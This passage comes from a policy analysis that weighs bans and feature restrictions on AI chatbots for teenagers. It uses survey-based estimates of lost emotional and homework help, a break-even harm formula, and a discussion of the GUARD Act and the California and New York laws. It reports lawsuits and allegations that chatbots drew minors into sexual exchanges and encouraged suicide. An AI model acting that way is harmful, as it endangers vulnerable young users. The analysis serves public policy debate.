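McClain and colleagues found that 12 percent of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

| Emotional support | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per 1,000 teenagers | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Legitimate share | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share truly helped | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share not replaced | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Teenagers who lose help | about 1 | about 19 | about 60 |

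One can argue for values near either end. Nearly all young people who ask a chatbot for emotional advice call it helpful, but that doesn't show they got better. The low value for replacement matches the share of children, one in ten, who would turn first to a chatbot or to no one about their feelings. Teenagers who already confide in chatbots may have fewer people to ask, so 0.7 isn't absurd either.

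The legitimate share could be lower than any of these values. If it were 0.18, the proportion of parents who accept chatbots for emotional support, the middle estimate would fall from 19 to about 4.

Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their middle values, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Input | Range | Teenagers who lose help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate share | 0.5 to 0.9 | 12 to 22 |
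| Share truly helped | 0.2 to 0.8 | 8 to 31 |
| Share not replaced | 0.1 to 0.7 | 5 to 34 |

Together, the three unmeasured inputs change the estimate about fifty-fold. The choice of survey matters much less. In the 2026 census by Common Sense Media, about 32 percent of all children aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or problems with AI, which is 2.7 times Pew's figure. Leaving out the younger children raises the census figure to about 38 percent, or 3.2 times Pew's, and using it would raise the middle estimate from 19 to about 61. Sampling error in Pew's survey matters even less, moving the estimate only between about 16 and 23.

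Another survey gives a figure between the two. According to Education Week (2026), the child-safety group Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 in 2025 and found that 29 percent had asked chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic, and 30 percent had sought help from them after something scary or confusing. Thorn's questions are broader than Pew's because they include sensitive topics that involve no distress, but they're also narrower because they can leave out problems such as a row with a friend.

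For homework, Pew's 54 percent gives 540 users. If 60 percent of them get legitimate help, half of those learn something from it, and 30 percent of those find no replacement, the result is:

540 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 49

This answer is just as uncertain. A strict judge might count only 37 percent of homework users as getting legitimate help, while a lenient one might count 75 percent. Combining those values with the low and high values for the other two inputs from the first table gives a range of 4 to about 227.

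The homework estimate also covers only the pupils who lose something and leaves out those who would learn more without answers to copy. Adding 49 to 19 would overstate the number of teenagers who lose help, because some would lose both kinds.

### When the teenagers who benefit most have nobody else

The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the inputs are unrelated, and they probably aren't. In Common Sense Media's census, 46 percent of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 36 percent of other AI users. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 22 percent agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't find it hard at all. A shy boy may gain more than his classmates from rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot, and he is also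 less likely to have a friend to rehearse it with.

Suppose 100 teenagers get legitimate emotional support from a chatbot, and 40 of them are isolated:

| | Isolated | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Truly helped | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Not replaced | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Lose help | 22 | 4 | 26 |

Multiplying the averages in the last column, which are the same as in the middle case above, gives only 20 teenagers who lose help (100 × 0.5 × 0.4). Calculating each group separately gives 26, of whom 22 are isolated. The same correction would raise the middle estimate from 19 to about 25 per 1,000. It would also mean that the typical teenager who loses help has few friends, rather than being an average teenager.

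For homework, 49 could instead be too high, if the pupils with the fewest other sources of help also learn the least from the chatbot. A pupil with nobody at home to explain fractions may be the one most tempted to let the chatbot do the worksheet.

### Banning companions or banning every chatbot

A ban on companion chatbots alone should take away much less than a ban on every chatbot. In principle, it leaves homework help as it was. For emotional support, suppose that a third of the 120 users get it from a companion, and that only a fifth of those it helps find no replacement, because they can still talk to ChatGPT or Gemini. About 3 teenagers per 1,000 would then lose help, rather than 19:

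40 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.2

Some teenagers would also lose role-play, which an assistant may replace less well. The companion ban would prevent less harm too. A law that covered only products like Character.AI would not have applied to ChatGPT, the product involved in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death.

The difference between the two bans depends on how a law defines a companion, and the GUARD Act shows how hard that is to define. Its original version covered chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate interpersonal or emotional interaction, which arguably includes a tutor that says "good question." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, warned that this version could stop a high-school student from asking a homework tool about algebra.

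Lawmakers have since narrowed the bill to systems that "engage in interactions involving emotional disclosures" or present a persistent character, according to EFF's analysis of the amended text. This protects most homework help. But a teenager can make an emotional disclosure to any assistant, for example by telling it about a bad day, so a broad reading might still cover ChatGPT. In that case, the loss of emotional support would return to about 19 per 1,000.

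Companies might also turn minors away to be safe. The amended bill raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, and EFF expects small developers in particular to block younger users or drop conversational features. If companies that serve a quarter of teenage homework users did this, and those pupils didn't switch to another assistant, about 12 per 1,000 would lose homework help under a law that wasn't meant to affect it. They could switch easily as long as one good assistant stayed open to them.

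### What is known about the harm

In Robb and Mann's 2025 survey, 72 percent of teenagers had used a chatbot companion. Of those users, 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, including 6 percent who felt this way frequently. This means that about 245 in every 1,000 teenagers had felt uncomfortable, about 43 of them frequently.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 17 percent of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK. The share was 13 percent among those aged 13 to 15 and 21 percent among those aged 16 and 17. Assuming equal numbers at each age, this comes to about 120 per 1,000 teenagers.

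Comparing these 120 or 245 teenagers with the 19 who lose support would be a mistake. A swear word and a sexual advance both count as something that wasn't OK, and most of these experiences probably did no lasting damage. The estimate of lost help leaves out teenagers who gained nothing and those who could get the same help elsewhere, but the harm figures haven't been reduced in a similar way. The harm figures also miss teenagers who were harmed without noticing.

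The families of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer allege the most severe harm, claiming in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to the boys' deaths by suicide. The Setzer case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. These allegations are serious enough to justify stronger safeguards before anyone can work out how often chatbots cause deaths. The lawsuits can't establish that rate, because it would require a count of all such deaths, including any that nobody has linked to a chatbot.

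Evidence that a teenager used a chatbot before dying is also not enough to show that the chatbot helped cause the death. Suppose 1,000 teenagers died by suicide in a year, and 64 percent of all teenagers used chatbots, as in Pew's survey. About 640 of those who died would have been users even if no chatbot had influenced anyone. The transcripts in a particular case can be much stronger evidence, but it is still hard to know what would have happened without the conversations. Any deaths that chatbots helped prevent are also missing from this evidence, since a girl who took a chatbot's advice to wake her mother won't appear in a lawsuit.

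### The break-even point

Without a rate of serious harm, an analyst can still work out how high it would have to be for a ban to be worth its cost. On a yearly basis, a ban prevents more than it takes away if:

e × r × S > L

Here r is the number of serious harms that chatbots cause per 1,000 teenagers, e is the share of them that the ban prevents, S is the cost of each harm, and L is the value of the help that the 1,000 teenagers lose. The break-even rate is:

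r* = L ÷ (e × S)

For example, take a ban that costs 19.2 teenagers per 1,000 their emotional support. Suppose a year of that support is worth $800 to each of them, roughly what a gain of 0.2 points in life satisfaction for three months is worth under the British Treasury's method. L is then $15,360. Suppose also that the only serious harm is death, that preventing one is worth $10 million, and that the ban prevents 40 percent of the deaths because some teenagers move to riskier services. Then:

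r* = 15,360 ÷ (0.4 × 10,000,000) ≈ 0.004 per 1,000

That is about 4 deaths per million teenagers a year. There are about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so the harm the ban prevents would equal the loss it causes if chatbots caused about 80 deaths a year in that age group. The threshold would be about 5 deaths with the low estimate of lost support and about 250 with the high estimate. Nobody knows whether the true number is above or below any of these thresholds.

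The calculation should also include sexual exploitation, self-harm and lost sleep, which would lower the threshold. The threshold would be higher if the ban also removed homework help, or if the analyst counted the distress of current users who lose a companion. If so many teenagers moved to worse services that the ban prevented no harm overall, e would be zero or negative, and no rate of harm could justify the ban.

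### Severe harm and replaceable help

The best case for a ban is that the worst harms, such as death, are permanent, while teenagers can replace most of the help by asking someone else or catching up later. On the values above, preventing one death is worth as much as a year of support for 12,500 teenagers, so supporters of a ban don't have to claim that serious harm is common. Robb and Mann argue that "the potential for serious harm outweighs any benefits" until companies check ages properly and redesign companions so that they don't manipulate users or make them dependent. They add that because nearly three quarters of teenagers have used companions, harm to even a small percentage of them affects many people.

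The senators behind the GUARD Act make a similar case. According to The Record, they argue that chatbots have drawn minors into sexual exchanges and encouraged some to kill themselves. Two of them, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also doubt the benefits. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that they asked Google nine questions about its AI in schools, citing concern that children were becoming dependent on it for schoolwork and emotional support. If they are right about dependence, L is smaller than teenagers' own answers suggest, and some of what it counts as a loss may even be a gain.

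Another argument concerns the burden of proof. In an Associated Press report that Education Week carried, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan compared chatbots with cribs and car seats, which manufacturers have to design to be safe. On this view, parents don't have to show that a chatbot is harmful, and uncertainty counts against the product until the company shows that it is safe.

Nobody has shown that teenagers could replace the help they would lose. The estimate is most sensitive to the share they would not replace, which may be highest among isolated teenagers. Losing some kinds of help can also cause irreversible harm. A boy who doesn't learn that his sudden pain is an emergency may suffer permanent damage by morning. Rare benefits add up across a large population just as rare harms do. If a chatbot gave such a warning to one in 10,000 of America's 21 million teenagers, it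 would reach about 2,100 of them.

Even so, the case for a ban is strong for a companion chatbot that readily produces sexual material for minors, particularly if teenagers can still get support and stories from a safer product. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that a pupil mostly asks about chemistry, because a ban would remove much help that has little to do with the harms in the lawsuits.

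### Ordinary help and broad rules

In October 2025, Governor Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges with a child. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), he called the interactions that the bill aimed to stop "abhorrent", but feared that its restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban minors from using such products at all. He also argued that teenagers can't prepare for a future full of AI without using it.

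A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, explained how a ban could arise by accident. A general-purpose assistant might give weight-loss tips that help most people but encourage someone with an eating disorder. Because a company can foresee this, it might be unable to show that its chatbot was incapable of causing the harm. Its safest course would be to turn away everyone under 18.

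Bauer-Kahan disagreed. She said the bill targeted the most harmful characteristics of chatbots and would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a lobbying campaign by technology companies. Lobbying may help explain Newsom's decision, but it doesn't show that his prediction was wrong.

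The bill's definition gives Bauer-Kahan's side some support. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a companion chatbot was one that simulated a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could probably have escaped the definition by switching off one of these features for minors. But the trade group had reason to worry, because the analysis also says the definition could include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A nervous company might have banned minors rather than face a legal argument about which questions are emotional.

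Companies have responded to the risks in different ways even without such a law. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, and OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. So the prediction that broad rules would lead companies to exclude minors is plausible for some and doubtful for others.

Newsom's point about preparation is weaker. Nobody has measured what a teenager gains from starting to use chatbots at 14 rather than 18, and the bill was aimed at companion chatbots, which aren't an obvious way to learn to use AI at work. Tech:NYC also objected to New York's law, arguing that minors need tools that help them prepare for careers, according to The Straits Times, but the law still lets chatbots answer questions directly. The group's complaint that the wording is vague is easier to defend, because the law doesn't define "personal opinions", "emotional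 appeals" or "flattery", as The Indian Express reported.

EFF's best example is a family that decides a chatbot is helping an isolated teenager practise talking to people. Under the amended GUARD Act, his parents could judge the risk carefully and still find it hard to give him access. Supporters of the bill can answer that many parents don't know what their children discuss with chatbots, and that a parent's permission won't make a dangerous product safe. Both points are fair, but they apply less to parents who read the conversations with their son. A rule that allowed supervised practice would preserve help for the teenagers most likely to have no other source of it, though it wouldn't help those whose parents are the problem.

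### Removing features and keeping access

Supporters of feature restrictions hope to avoid this choice by removing the parts of a chatbot that seem most dangerous and leaving the rest. Newsom took this approach in September 2026 when he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. A company would have had less reason to support a law that it expected would force it to turn away its teenage users.

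Members of Congress have proposed similar rules. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced by Senators Curtis and Schiff, would set federal requirements for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). It is hard to think of any legitimate help teenagers would lose if chatbots stopped doing either.

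Other features are harder to remove without losing something useful. Governor Hochul presented New York's limits on memory as a way to stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information, and many teenagers would probably welcome the privacy. But memory saves a teenager from explaining her problem again, and it can also make a chatbot safer. A gloomy remark that may mean little once is a reason to urge her to seek help if she repeats it every night for two weeks, and a chatbot that can't use earlier sessions may miss the pattern.

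The ban on unprompted questions about emotions involves a similar trade-off. Such questions can keep a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning, but banning them might also stop a chatbot from asking a boy who has mentioned being hit whether he feels safe at home. A court might allow that question as a direct response to what he said. Removing a chatbot's warmth also involves a trade-off, because the children who would miss it most may also be the most likely to depend on it.

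To choose between a feature restriction and a ban, a legislator should compare the two rules with each other, as well as with having no rule. The ban is better only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra help it removes:

(e_ban − e_features) × r × S > L_ban − L_features

Suppose the restrictions take away a quarter of the value that a ban would, or $3,840 per 1,000 teenagers in the earlier example, and prevent 30 percent of the deaths, while the ban prevents 40 percent. The ban would take away another $11,520 per 1,000 teenagers to prevent another 10 percent of the deaths. It would be the better choice only if chatbots caused more than about 240 deaths a year among American teenagers, three times the earlier threshold. If the restrictions prevented only 5 percent of the deaths, the threshold would fall to about 70, and the ban would be much easier to justify.
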